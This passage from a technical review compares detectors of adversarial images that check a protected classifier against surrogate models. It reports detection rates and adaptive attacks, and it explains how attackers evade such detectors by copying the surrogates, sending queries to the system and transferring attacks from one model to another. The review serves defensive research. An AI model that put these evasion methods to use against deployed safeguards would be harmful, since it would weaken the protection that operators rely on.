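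On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the label check rarely flags failed attacks. It flagged 6.69% of failed adversarial examples on MNIST with SimpleNet and 6.23% on Fashion-MNIST, whereas the confidence check flagged 85.64% and 97.70%. This is expected because f still gives the right label after a failed attack, and g usually does too. On CIFAR-10 the label check flagged 60.94% of failed examples, probably because the surrogates there take f's activations as input, and an attack can disturb those without changing f's label. An operator who wants early warning that someone is probing the system therefore can't rely on comparing labels alone.

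### Results by attack

The average detection rates depend on how one weights the attacks. The published figures match a mean over seven attack families, in which Carlini–Wagner counts as much as the three PGD settings combined or the 11 universal settings combined. If all 23 settings had equal weight, the CIFAR-10 averages would be 72.8% for the label check, 94.5% for the distance check and 92.7% for the confidence check. The label check would trail the confidence check by 20 points instead of 7.

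The differences between attacks are much larger than the differences between averages. On CIFAR-10, Feldsar and colleagues found these detection rates (the distortion column is their own measure of the average change to an image, rounded to two decimals):

| Attack | Distortion | Label | Distance | Confidence | Label and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.00 | 83.59% | 68.54% | 53.50% | 84.65% |
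| DeepFool | 0.00 | 83.04% | 68.42% | 57.31% | 83.33% |
| JSMA | 0.03 | 91.34% | 82.83% | 69.91% | 90.12% |
| FGSM, mean of three limits | 0.20 to 0.56 | 76.77% | 99.94% | 100% | 100% |
| BIM, at each limit | 0.12 to 0.17 | 85.26% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 0.13 | 56.23% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD, 0.2 | 0.23 | 19.91% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD, 0.3 | 0.32 | 22.64% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
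| Universal JSMA | 0.34 | 57.32% | 57.32% | 52.44% | 47.56% |
| Other universal, mean of ten | 0.04 to 0.34 | 77.53% | 99.63% | 99.84% | 99.42% |

The label check misses most PGD examples, and the confidence check misses nearly half of the Carlini–Wagner examples. A likely reason is that the two attacks leave the activations of f, which are the surrogates' only input on CIFAR-10, in different places. Carlini–Wagner stops as soon as it crosses f's class boundary. The surrogates' boundaries are slightly different, so the same activations often still fall on the true class's side. The label check then detects that the labels differ. But g may have fairly high confidence in the true class, in which case the confidence check raises no alarm.

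PGD keeps changing the image long after f misclassifies it. This pushes the activations deep into the region of the wrong class, and the surrogates, which take those activations as input, usually give the same wrong label. At these limits, though, the activations probably no longer resemble those of any clean image, and at least one surrogate's confidence drops below its threshold.

On MNIST with SimpleNet, the confidence check had the opposite weakness. It caught every Carlini–Wagner example but only 50.34% of BIM examples and 54.62% of PGD examples at a limit of 0.1. The thresholds explain much of this. Clean digits are so easy to classify that the support vector machine's threshold was 99.94%, and an image near the boundary raised an alarm even if its confidence was only slightly reduced. On CIFAR-10 the same kind of surrogate had a threshold of about 52%, so an image could have quite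 low confidence without raising an alarm. BIM and PGD got past the MNIST threshold by moving the activations far enough to bring the surrogates' confidence close to 100%. Larger changes were again easier to catch, and the detection rate for BIM rose to 73.38% at 0.2 and 91.80% at 0.3.

Universal JSMA is an exception to the split between small and large changes. It alters the image a good deal, yet each of the three checks caught only 52% to 57% of its successful examples. Feldsar and colleagues observed that it adds the same amount to every pixel, which only brightens the image. The result is still an ordinary photograph, so its activations may well look ordinary too. The attack fooled DenseNet on only 11.7% of images, and the published percentages are consistent with a total of 82 successful examples in the test.

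Other cells are based on even fewer images. FGSM at 0.1 rarely fooled SimpleNet, and the three checks' detection rates of 72.41%, 77.59% and 81.03% are consistent with detecting 42, 45 and 47 out of 58 examples. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

On CIFAR-10, the label check caught 85.26% of BIM examples and 56.23% of PGD examples at a limit of 0.1, although the two attacks distorted the images about equally and differ mainly in PGD's random starting point. The BIM figure is also identical at all three limits. Nothing in the design of the attacks readily explains these results, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the exact figure for either one.

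### What the combination gained

On CIFAR-10, the combined label and confidence check matches the confidence check on FGSM, BIM and PGD, and stays close to the label check on Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and JSMA. It also raises fewer false alarms than the confidence check alone (4.71% against 7.29%). On universal JSMA, it does worse than either check alone.

Feldsar and colleagues give the combination's average detection rate on CIFAR-10 as 98.26%, almost certainly a misprint for 93.26%, which is the mean over the seven families, calculated as for the other columns. Their F1 score (the harmonic rate with β = 1) is 94.26. With 95.29% of clean images left alone, a detection rate of 93.26% gives exactly that score, whereas 98.26% would give 96.75. The corrected figure is still 5 points above the distance check's average, with fewer false alarms.

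The gain was much smaller on the easier datasets. On Fashion-MNIST the combination caught 98.65% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 6.38%. The confidence check caught less than one percentage point fewer, with a false-positive rate of 5.49%. On MNIST with SimpleNet the combination caught 93.21%, about two points more than the label check, but raised more than twice as many false alarms.

### Tuning on a single attack

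In the main tests, the 300 tuning images per setting came from the same attacks as the test images. Feldsar and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound for a defender who knows a lot about future attacks. They therefore repeated the selection with tuning images from one attack at a time, and once with no adversarial examples, using a support vector machine as the only surrogate.

The individual thresholds come from clean images, so the tuning set mainly determines which surrogates enter the combination. On MNIST, the choice of tuning set had little effect on the combined scores of the label and distance checks, but tuning on Carlini–Wagner or FGSM raised the distance check's false-positive rate to 9.21%. The confidence check was less stable, and its chosen surrogates missed many BIM and PGD examples when the tuning set held only Carlini–Wagner, JSMA, DeepFool or FGSM examples.

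Results on CIFAR-10 were more sensitive to the choice of tuning attack. All three checks struggled with BIM and PGD after tuning on any of those four attacks, although the label check's overall score varied least. The 100% entries in the CIFAR-10 table, where the distance and confidence checks caught every BIM and PGD example, come from tuning sets that included such examples. A defender who had prepared only for Carlini–Wagner would have had a much weaker detector against BIM and PGD.

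Tuning on Carlini–Wagner alone gave the worst results for all three checks on all three datasets. Apparently, a surrogate that is good at detecting examples just across the boundary may not be good at detecting those far beyond it. Feldsar and colleagues recommend BIM or PGD for a defender who can generate only one attack, since the resulting detectors came closest to the best ones. Tuning on universal perturbations sometimes gave better results, but that tuning set contained universal versions of several attacks, so it was not really a single-attack test.

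Skipping the tuning was a reasonable choice. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the single support vector machine did about as well as the tuned combinations. On CIFAR-10, the largest drop was in the confidence check's combined score, which fell from 89.24 to 83.66. The single surrogate needs no adversarial examples for tuning, so an unrepresentative set of them cannot make it worse.

Results from a newer detector also support training on PGD. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on the responses of models like CLIP. It was tested on CIFAR-10 and two other image collections, with three versions of the underlying model. After training on PGD examples alone, the detector still separated clean images well from Carlini–Wagner, AutoAttack and two further kinds of attack. This is indirect evidence for the surrogate designs, because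 the detector learns from one model's responses instead of comparing two classifiers. Training on a small-change attack such as Carlini–Wagner and testing on PGD would be more demanding, because the shallow surrogates had trouble in that direction.

### The size of the alterations

The limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are about 3, 6 and 10 times the 8/255 that is usual for colour photographs. A limit of 0.3 is common for MNIST, where the digits are nearly black and white and remain readable under heavy noise. On CIFAR-10, the same limit lets the attacker shift every colour value by 30% of its range, which a person would notice at once. Many of the large-change examples in the CIFAR-10 table are therefore not adversarial examples in the usual sense of images that look unaltered.

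The label check's detection rate may be higher for realistic attacks than the published rates. On Fashion-MNIST, its detection rate fell as the limit grew from 0.1 to 0.3, from 89.77% to 75.49% for FGSM and from 86.80% to 74.78% for BIM. On CIFAR-10, it fell sharply for PGD between 0.1 and 0.2. With a smaller change, g may predict the true label more often, in which case the label check would do better at 8/255 than at the limits tested.

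The distance and confidence checks could lose more detection performance against smaller attacks. Their perfect scores on CIFAR-10 all come from attacks with large distortions, and they did far worse on Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, whose distortions round to zero. PGD at 8/255 would fall somewhere in between, in a range that Feldsar and colleagues did not measure. A smaller attack should be harder to detect whenever the detector relies on the attack visibly changing g's output. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* found this pattern for pairs of models that locate objects, where the AUC rose as the attack became stronger because the two outputs became less consistent.

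### PID on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Han and colleagues tested PID on smaller alterations and a wider range of attacks. They ran PGD and AutoAttack with limits of 1/255 and 8/255. They ran Carlini–Wagner with two values of κ, the margin by which the wrong class must lead the others before the attack counts as successful. They included DeepFool, Square, the Triangle Attack and VNI-FGSM once each, with VNI-FGSM limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet.

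The table gives PID's AUC with the transformer ViT-L/16 as g, and with VGG19 (CIFAR-10) or ResNet50 (ImageNet) as f. The brackets show the share of attacked images on which the attack fooled f:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, normal f | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained f | ImageNet, normal f | ImageNet, adversarially trained f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 99.81% (38%) | 99.87% (5%) | 98.45% (95%) | 95.98% (11%) |
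| PGD, 8/255 | 98.54% (100%) | 99.68% (45%) | 98.54% (100%) | 96.17% (76%) |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 99.85% (46%) | 99.88% (6%) | 98.74% (100%) | 98.20% (13%) |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 98.71% (100%) | 99.69% (51%) | 98.90% (100%) | 97.83% (82%) |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 99.93% (100%) | 99.91% (62%) | 98.17% (100%) | 97.23% (31%) |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 1 | 99.45% (100%) | 99.90% (78%) | 98.20% (100%) | 97.11% (71%) |
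| DeepFool | 99.86% (100%) | 99.55% (100%) | 98.36% (100%) | 98.06% (100%) |
| Square | 99.88% (100%) | 99.82% (45%) | 97.80% (100%) | 96.90% (62%) |
| Triangle Attack | 99.85% (100%) | 99.82% (100%) | 97.80% (100%) | 98.34% (99%) |
| VNI-FGSM | 97.02% (89%) | 94.90% (3%) | 98.11% (98%) | 92.23% (9%) |
| Average AUC | 99.29% | 99.30% | 98.31% | 96.81% |

These results vary less than those of the shallow surrogates, and no attack brings the AUC below 92%. PID detects Square and the Triangle Attack, which don't use f's gradients, about as well as the attacks that do. Lower values on ImageNet are expected because many of its 1,000 classes are similar, such as breeds of dog, so even a good g will more often give only moderate probability to the correct label of a clean image.

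PID performs worst against VNI-FGSM on both adversarially trained models, but these AUCs are computed from few examples. The attack fooled VGG19 on 3.48% of images, or about 258, and ResNet50 on 9.24%, or about 92. A rough calculation puts the standard error of the AUC at 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 2 points on ImageNet. Both AUCs are more than 4 points below their averages, so the weakness is probably real, though its size on ImageNet is uncertain.

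Unlike PGD examples, VNI-FGSM examples have to transfer to f from another network, which probably explains the weakness. The few that fool an adversarially trained f are likely to be those that transfer unusually well, and some of them probably fool the transformer too. A low success rate doesn't explain the weakness, because PGD at 1/255 fooled the adversarially trained VGG19 almost as rarely, on 4.92% of images, and PID's AUC for those was 99.87%.

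The averages also make the choice of surrogate on ImageNet look clearer than it is. With the adversarially trained ResNet50 as f, the transformer averages 96.81%, against 95.06% for ConvNeXt-S, the adversarially trained convolutional network. Nearly all of that lead comes from PGD and AutoAttack at 1/255, where ConvNeXt-S reached only 87.17% and 88.82%. Over the other eight settings, the transformer averages 96.7% and ConvNeXt-S 96.8%. Against VNI-FGSM, the transformer was the weakest of the three surrogates that Han and colleagues tried, at 92.23%, behind CLIP at 93.39% and ConvNeXt-S at 94.03%. The 1/255 attacks succeeded on only about one image in eight or nine, so a defender of this f might reasonably prefer ConvNeXt-S.

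### From AUC to a detection rate

Han and colleagues suggest a threshold that flags 5% of clean inputs, but they report only AUC and not how many attacks PID would catch at that threshold. The AUC does set a minimum. Suppose the detector catches a share d of attacks when it flags 5% of clean inputs. At stricter thresholds it can't catch more than d, and at looser ones it can't catch more than everything. The area under the curve is therefore at most 0.05d + 0.95, which gives

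d ≥ (AUC − 0.95) / 0.05

At the average AUCs, PID therefore catches at least 85.8% of attacks on the normally trained VGG19 and 86.0% on the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, the minimum is 66.2% with normal training and 36.2% with adversarial training. The formula gives no minimum for VNI-FGSM attacks on the adversarially trained models, where the AUC is below 95%.

PID's true detection rates are probably well above these minimums, which assume an unusually shaped ROC curve. But the calculation shows that a high AUC is compatible with a wide range of detection rates at the threshold an operator would use. Publishing the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate would have resolved this uncertainty without a new experiment.

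### Why the two studies do not give a ranking

CIFAR-10 is the only dataset the studies share, and the protected models, attack limits and measures differ even on it. The closest comparison is on the Carlini–Wagner attack, because it searches for a small change and has no preset L∞ limit. For κ = 0 and the normally trained VGG19, PID's AUC of 99.93% implies a detection rate of at least 98.6% at 5% false positives. The best detection rate for shallow surrogates on the same attack was 84.65% at 4.71% false positives.

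The 5% false-positive rate probably refers to different clean images in the two papers, so PID's apparent advantage may not be real. Han and colleagues appear to use only clean images that f classifies correctly, while Feldsar and colleagues describe theirs only as unmodified. If VGG19's ordinary mistakes get scores like those of adversarial examples, PID's detection rate would be at most about 81% at a threshold that flags 5% of all clean images, as calculated earlier. PID could therefore be much better than the shallow surrogates on this attack or no better, depending on which clean images are counted.

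The two defenses also need different resources. The shallow surrogates for CIFAR-10 need f's internal activations and are selected using adversarial examples. PID needs only f's label and no adversarial examples, but it runs a large transformer on every input. If PID has an advantage, much of it may come from the quality of that transformer rather than from how PID compares the models. A fair test would run both kinds of surrogate with the same f on the same attacks, and set both thresholds on the same clean images.

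### Replications and results from 2026

No independent re-test of either detector appears to have been published. The broad comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues, which tested eight detectors on four datasets, predates both. This matters because detectors in this field often do worse when other researchers test them. Han and colleagues got lower figures for SID, the earlier surrogate detector, than its developers did. Feldsar and colleagues could not reproduce the published CIFAR-10 results for feature squeezing, although they used the same settings and protected model. They suspect the cause was a small technical difference in how they generated the attacks, which was whether the network they attacked ended before or after the softmax.

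The nearest results from 2026 are in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, which compares the outputs of two models that analyse the same scene for different purposes. The AUC was above 85% for every pair and above 95% for most, whichever model the attacker targeted, and the best pairs reached 99.9%. These figures are in the same range as PID's, which makes it more plausible that comparing models works beyond the few classifiers in the two main studies. They do not confirm PID's numbers, because the task is so different from plain classification.

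*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) detects attacks with CLIP, one of PID's possible surrogates, without using f's output. The method relies on the observation that adversarial changes shift CLIP's internal description of an image in a consistent direction. It measures that shift by comparing the image with a small set of captions, and it needs no examples of the attack. f's ordinary mistakes, which are a large source of false alarms in PID, can't cause them here. But the detector also can't use the most direct evidence of a successful attack, which is a confident label from f that is implausible according to a second model.

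## When the attacker knows about the surrogate

The main experiments measured detection rates on attacks aimed only at f. An adaptive attacker also has to avoid detection by g, which usually requires an input that makes both models give the same wrong answer. How closely the answers must match depends on the check, and the confidence check requires only that g assign high confidence to some class.

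Adding g makes the attacker's task harder, because fewer inputs get past both models than fool f alone. But a detection rate against attackers who don't know about g doesn't measure how much harder. Suppose 99 out of 100 alterations of some image that fool f also set off the alarm. An attacker who picks one without regard to g will fail 99% of the time. An attacker who can test candidates on g, or on a good copy of it, needs about 100 tries to find one that passes, and a directed search may need far fewer.

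Researchers usually test a defence against an attacker with full knowledge of it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that full knowledge allows the strongest attacks, and so the most accurate measure of robustness. Independent re-tests have broken many published detectors, including ten in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

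### Shallow surrogates and a partly informed attacker

Feldsar and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker complete knowledge of f and partial knowledge of the detector. The attacker knew which check and which kinds of surrogate the defender used, the training options, and the target false-positive rate. The attacker didn't have the surrogates' learned parameters or the original training images, so it trained its own copies of the surrogates on similar public data (EMNIST in place of MNIST, and STL-10 in place of CIFAR-10). The researchers left out Fashion-MNIST because they knew of no suitable substitute.

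The test used about 100 images per dataset, all of which f classified correctly and the detector left alone. The attacker searched for altered versions that would fool both f and the copied detector, using only the models' outputs. Feldsar and colleagues then ran the results through the real detector:

| Data and check | Detection, unaware attackers | Detection, adaptive attacker | Average queries per image, adaptive attacker |
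|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, label | 91.35% | 74.26% | 425 |
| MNIST, distance | 91.99% | 16.83% | 1,181 |
| MNIST, confidence | 89.12% | 89.11% | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, label | 75.52% | 69.30% | 2,568 |
| CIFAR-10, distance | 87.93% | 51.48% | 439 |
| CIFAR-10, confidence | 82.32% | 72.27% | 2,156 |

When the attacker knew about the surrogate, average detection across the three checks fell from 90.8% to 60.1% on MNIST and from 81.9% to 64.4% on CIFAR-10. The distance check, which did best overall against unaware attackers, fell from 92% to 17% on MNIST. Feldsar and colleagues conclude that their detection rates don't drop significantly, which is fair for the confidence check on MNIST and perhaps for the label check on CIFAR-10, but not for the distance check on MNIST. The effect of the attacker's extra knowledge is uncertain, because the rates for unaware and aware attackers come from different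 attacks, and the study doesn't report how often the checks would catch the aware attacker's search if that search ignored the checks.

The samples are small too. With about 100 images, a measured rate of 72% is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 80%, so the difference between the label and confidence checks on CIFAR-10 may be due to chance.

Having to fool the detector too mainly increased the attacker's computing time. Fooling f alone took an average of 51 queries on MNIST and 174 on CIFAR-10. The L2 distance between the altered images and the originals grew only slightly, by 11% to 18% on MNIST and 3% to 9% on CIFAR-10. Since the attacker had f and a copy of the detector, they could run all the queries on their own computer, where the defender would never see them.

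### Why the distance check failed

Feldsar and colleagues blame the distance check's loose thresholds, which averaged 0.85 on MNIST and 0.71 on CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 2. An image can pass a threshold of 0.85 even when f and g give it different labels. Suppose that, for a picture of a 3, f assigns probabilities of 0.49 to "3" and 0.51 to "8", while g assigns 0.91 and 0.09. The distance is 0.42 + 0.42 = 0.84, so the image passes, and the attacker has fooled f with hardly any effect on g.

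This happened often. In Feldsar and colleagues' tests, the label check caught 80.19% of the MNIST images made to evade the distance check, and 78.22% of the CIFAR-10 images. At least 63% of the MNIST images and 27% of the CIFAR-10 images therefore passed the distance check but failed the label check. These rates don't show that the label check would withstand an attack aimed at it, because the attacker stopped as soon as the copied distance check raised no alarm and never tried to make the labels match.

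The voting rule may explain why MNIST fared so much worse. In the main experiments, the MNIST distance check needed votes from two of three surrogates, and the decision tree almost never voted. If the adaptive test used the same rule, the attacker had to avoid a vote from only one of the other two surrogates. The published average threshold of 0.85 is the mean for those two, and including the tree would raise it to 1.21. On CIFAR-10 a single vote raised an alarm, so the attacker had to avoid votes from both surrogates.

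A lower threshold would close some of this gap, but it would also flag more clean inputs, because the shallow surrogates imitate f imperfectly.

### Why the confidence check held up

To evade the confidence check, the attacker has to fool f while keeping every surrogate's confidence above its threshold. On MNIST, the thresholds averaged 99.97%, but the lowest surrogate confidence on the adaptive images averaged 40.96%, so the search usually fell far short. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the thresholds averaged 63.30% and the lowest confidence averaged 48.46%.

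The MNIST search used 10,000.08 queries per image on average. An average so close to a round number suggests that nearly every search ran until it reached a limit of about 10,000. Feldsar and colleagues don't discuss such a limit, but if this is right, the 89.11% shows only that this search failed within that budget. A passing input might still exist, and a better search might find it. Feldsar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could adapt gradient-based methods to these surrogates, but they didn't try this. They also report no adaptive test of the combined label and confidence check, one of the two detectors they recommend.

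### PID and an attacker who knows both models

Han and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker for PID. This adaptive attacker had full knowledge of f and of the vision transformer they used as g, and tried to push both to the same wrong label. It could change the input by as much as in the stronger of their two PGD tests. The last column of the table shows the highest detection rate the AUC allows if the detector flags 5% of clean inputs. Loosening the threshold can't lower the detection rate, so the AUC is at least 0.95 times the detection rate at that 5% rate.

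| Data and protected model | AUC, PGD on f alone | AUC, adaptive attacker | Highest possible detection at 5% false positives, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normally trained f | 98.54% | 58.13% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained f | 99.68% | 87.19% | 92% |
| ImageNet, normally trained f | 98.54% | 79.28% | 83% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained f | 96.17% | 86.00% | 91% |

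With a normally trained f on CIFAR-10, the detector was not much better than guessing. Han and colleagues say performance dropped because convolutional networks and vision transformers are both vulnerable to adversarial examples. The difference in architecture helps a lot against an attack on f alone, but gives little protection when the attacker can target both models at once. The true detection rates could be far below the upper bounds in the last column, and none of the four AUCs is high enough to guarantee any detection at a 5% false positive rate.

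Adversarially training f helped a good deal, probably because the attacker had to use more of the permitted change on f, leaving less for g. Han and colleagues take this as a reason to combine detection with a robust model. But their adversarially trained VGG19 makes more mistakes on clean images, and PID flags most of those mistakes at any threshold below 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the setup that best resists the informed attacker therefore also raises the most false alarms.

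The adaptive results in both studies are upper limits on robustness, because each comes from a single attack in a single configuration and a better attack could lower it. A high figure may only mean that the attack was weak. For PID, 58.13% is good evidence that the detector fails with that f, since an attack has already achieved it, but 87.19% is only the best that a defender could hope for with the other f. Han and colleagues report only AUC for this test, not the share of images on which the adaptive attack fooled f. If that share was small for the adversarially trained models, the system as a whole was safer than the AUC suggests.

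### Robust detection implies robust classification

A detector only has to flag that something is wrong with an input, without finding the right label. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, with unlimited computing time, this makes detection easier than classification by at most a factor of two in the size of the change to the input.

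The theorem treats f and its detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image at distance ε if it accepts that image and labels it correctly, and if it rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. From any such system, Tramèr constructs a classifier that always gives a label:

1. Run the system on the image. If it accepts the image, return its label.
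2. If it rejects the image, search the surroundings, up to a distance of ε/2, for an image that it accepts, and return the label of that one.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

This classifier is robust at ε/2. Suppose the original system is robust on some clean image at 8/255, meaning that it accepts the clean image and correctly labels every image it accepts within 8/255 of it. An attacker then changes the clean image by at most 4/255. If the system accepts the altered image, the label is correct. If the system rejects it, the search will find an image that the system accepts, since the clean image is within 4/255 and is accepted. Any image the search finds is at most 4/255 from the altered image, so it is at most 8/255 from the clean one and its label is also correct.

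For a surrogate detector, the second step is to search for a nearby image on which f and g agree closely enough to stay below the threshold. Nobody can do this search reliably for deep networks, because the disagreement score depends on thousands of pixel values in a complicated way. The classifier is well defined but too slow to use. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr's argument depends on this.

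Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many. The converse of the theorem also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. But this detector also rejects clean images near a class boundary. It accepts and correctly labels a clean image only if the classifier is robust on that image, so a classifier that is robust on 79% of images yields a detector that might reject or mislabel up to 21% of clean ones.

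### What the theorem implies for published rates

Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether a claimed detection rate is plausible. At the time, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without extra data were robust on about 79% of images at 4/255. If a detector is robust on 90% of images at 8/255, the theorem implies that there is a classifier robust on 90% at 4/255, which would have been a large advance on a much-studied problem. Of 14 published detectors, 12 had claimed results of this kind, and none of the papers mentioned what their results implied for classification. One was feature squeezing. Its ImageNet results implied a robust accuracy of at least 67%, while the best classifier in the comparison reached 54%.

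To convert published rates, Tramèr subtracts the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and f's ordinary error rate from 100%. For Feldsar and colleagues' combined check on CIFAR-10, these are 4.71% false positives, 16.67% missed attacks and 5.52% ordinary errors, which leaves 73%. The miss rate is for DeepFool, the most often missed of the attacks that alter each image separately. Their smallest L∞ limit was 0.1, or about 26/255, so the implied classifier would be robust on 73% of images at half that, 13/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 44%.

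Feldsar and colleagues don't claim robustness against every possible attack, so this doesn't contradict their work. But anyone who takes their detection rates as evidence of such robustness must also accept that they imply a breakthrough in classification. The results of their own adaptive test make it more likely that the rates don't hold against every attack. The method is of little use for assessing PID, because an AUC alone doesn't give a false-positive rate and a miss rate at the same threshold.

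Tramèr acknowledges a gap in the argument. A classifier with unlimited computing time might be much more robust than any practical one, which would make a strong detector less surprising. Tramèr thinks this unlikely, because training data seems to be the bottleneck. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but this doesn't carry over to new ones. There is also a proof, for an artificial task, that more robustness requires more data regardless of computing power. This is evidence about present methods and doesn't settle the question in general.

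Defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the factor of two. One classifier has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4/255, and a separately developed detector has 37% at 8/255. A detector can therefore give roughly the same protection against changes twice as large, but this is a much smaller benefit than the near-perfect detection rates against unaware attackers suggest.

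### Can the surrogate stay secret?

This matters little if attackers never learn about g. Han and colleagues call the attacker with full knowledge an idealised case, pointing out that this attacker has everything while PID itself uses only f's outputs. They consider attacks without access to the models closer to real threats. Feldsar and colleagues accept that an attacker may well obtain f, because its weights are public or because enough queries allow a good imitation, but they argue that the detector is safer because the defender doesn't publish its parameters and nobody can query it.

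The usual reply comes from cryptography. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies Kerckhoffs' principle (1883), which holds that a system should remain secure when the enemy knows how it works. A defender following this principle can't count on keeping the method secret, but may keep a small piece of information secret if queries to the system reveal nothing about it. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) adds that the secret must be easy to replace, and uses a key that determines how the system scrambles each image before classification. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) takes the same approach with a detector, and assumes an adaptive attacker who knows the whole design except for one fixed string of secret bits.

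Keeping a surrogate's parameters secret gives less protection than keeping a random key secret. Knowing most of how a defender chose a random key needn't help an attacker guess it, but an attacker can use an approximation of the surrogate, because two models trained for the same task on similar data often make the same mistakes. In PID's ImageNet tests, g was a vision transformer with publicly available weights. If a defender did the same, the only secret would be which model they used, and there are few likely candidates. Even a wrong guess could help the attacker, because adversarial examples often transfer between vision transformers.

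An attacker can probably also query the detector. If the system visibly refuses flagged inputs, every input the attacker sends is a query, and the response shows whether the disagreement was above the threshold. A system that logs alarms silently reveals less, but it has to let the flagged input through or handle it in some other inconspicuous way.

Hiding the parameters still seems to have had some value in Feldsar and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-10, the search against the confidence check took 2,156 queries on average. If each search could use up to 10,000 queries, at most 22% of searches can have reached the limit without succeeding, so at least 78% found an image that passed the attacker's copy of the detector. The real detector still caught 72% of all the images, so at least half must have passed the copy but been caught by the real one. This protection may not last, since an attacker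 with data closer to the defender's could train a closer copy.

### What disclosure costs

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the value of a simpler secret, whether the defender has protected f at all. They studied transfer attacks in which the attacker's stand-in and the defender's f can each be ordinary or defended, meaning built to resist adversarial examples. The experiments covered nine attacks and 181 models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

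Attackers generally did better when their choice of an ordinary or defended stand-in matched the defender's model. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack raised the error rate by 4.61 percentage points when prepared on an ordinary stand-in and by 17.19 points when prepared on a defended one. Earlier evaluations used only ordinary stand-ins, so they underestimated the threat to defended models. With an adversarially trained f, PID's lowest AUCs against unaware attackers came from a transfer attack that Han and colleagues had prepared on an ordinary network. A defended stand-in might have lowered those AUCs further.

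Secrecy helps less than this suggests, because the attacker can often guess the defender's choice. To measure the effect of disclosure itself, Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to compare the case where both sides choose at the same time with the case where the attacker knows the defender's choice. Disclosure raised f's error rate by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and raised the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

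The attacker's knowledge does so little harm because a defended model is nearly always the better choice for the defender, and a sensible attacker will assume one without being told. Secrecy helps only if the defender sometimes uses an ordinary model instead. Against one attack on ImageNet, the best strategy was to do so about 22% of the time, so that the attacker couldn't be sure which stand-in model to prepare the attack on. A defender who always runs the same surrogate detector would probably gain little by hiding its existence.

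The study by Fenaux and colleagues didn't include surrogate detectors, and keeping the identity of g secret may help a defender more than keeping a yes-or-no fact about f secret. They suspect that switching between several very different defences would help more, but they didn't test this. With a surrogate detector, the defender could draw g at random from a pool for each input, and the attacker would need an input that works against most of the pool. The models would have to differ enough that adversarial examples rarely transfer between them. Each would disagree with f on different clean inputs and would need its own threshold to keep the false-positive rate at the chosen level.

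## Cleaning or altering the input instead of adding a model

A defender can also do without a second classifier by changing the input and running f on the result. Let T be an operation that blurs, simplifies or redraws an image x. Purification returns f(T(x)) instead of f(x). Self-comparison computes both and flags x if they differ by more than a threshold, so it is a surrogate detector in which g is f applied to T(x). A purifier returns a label for every input while a detector rejects some, so their published figures measure different things.

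In both uses, T has to remove the attacker's alteration and keep whatever f needs to recognise the object. If T changes the image too little, the attack still works, and if it changes the image too much, f starts to misclassify clean images.

### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues use very simple operations, one of which reduces the number of bits per colour value. Going from 8 bits to 5 reduces 256 levels to 32, spaced about eight of the original steps apart. A change of 1/255 moves a value to a different level only about one time in eight, and otherwise rounding removes it. A change of 8/255 nearly always moves the value to another level, so rounding to 5 bits does little against it.

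Smoothing removes changes that don't fit the surrounding pixels. A median filter with a 2×2 window sorts the four pixel values and keeps a middle one. If three pixels are 100, 101 and 102 and an attacker has raised the fourth to 240, the filter outputs 102. Non-local smoothing instead averages each small patch with similar patches nearby, which blurs edges less.

The detector then computes the L1 distance between f's two lists of probabilities, ‖f(x) − f(T(x))‖₁, and flags the input if the distance is above a threshold. This is the Distance Deviation formula with f(T(x)) in place of g(x). Xu and colleagues combined several squeezers and reported detection rates of 98% on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false positives. None of the eleven attacks was designed to evade the detector.

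### MagNet, PixelDefend and DiffPure

Later methods replace the fixed filter with a model of what clean images look like. MagNet, by Meng and Chen (2017), uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. After training on clean images only, the autoencoder reproduces ordinary images well and tends to lose unusual detail. MagNet has two stages:

1. The detector compares the image with its reconstruction, or compares f's probabilities for the two, and rejects the image if the difference is large.
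2. The reformer passes the reconstruction of every remaining image to f, which classifies that instead of the original.

The two stages suit different attacks. The comparison should detect large alterations, and the reconstruction may undo small ones that the detector missed.

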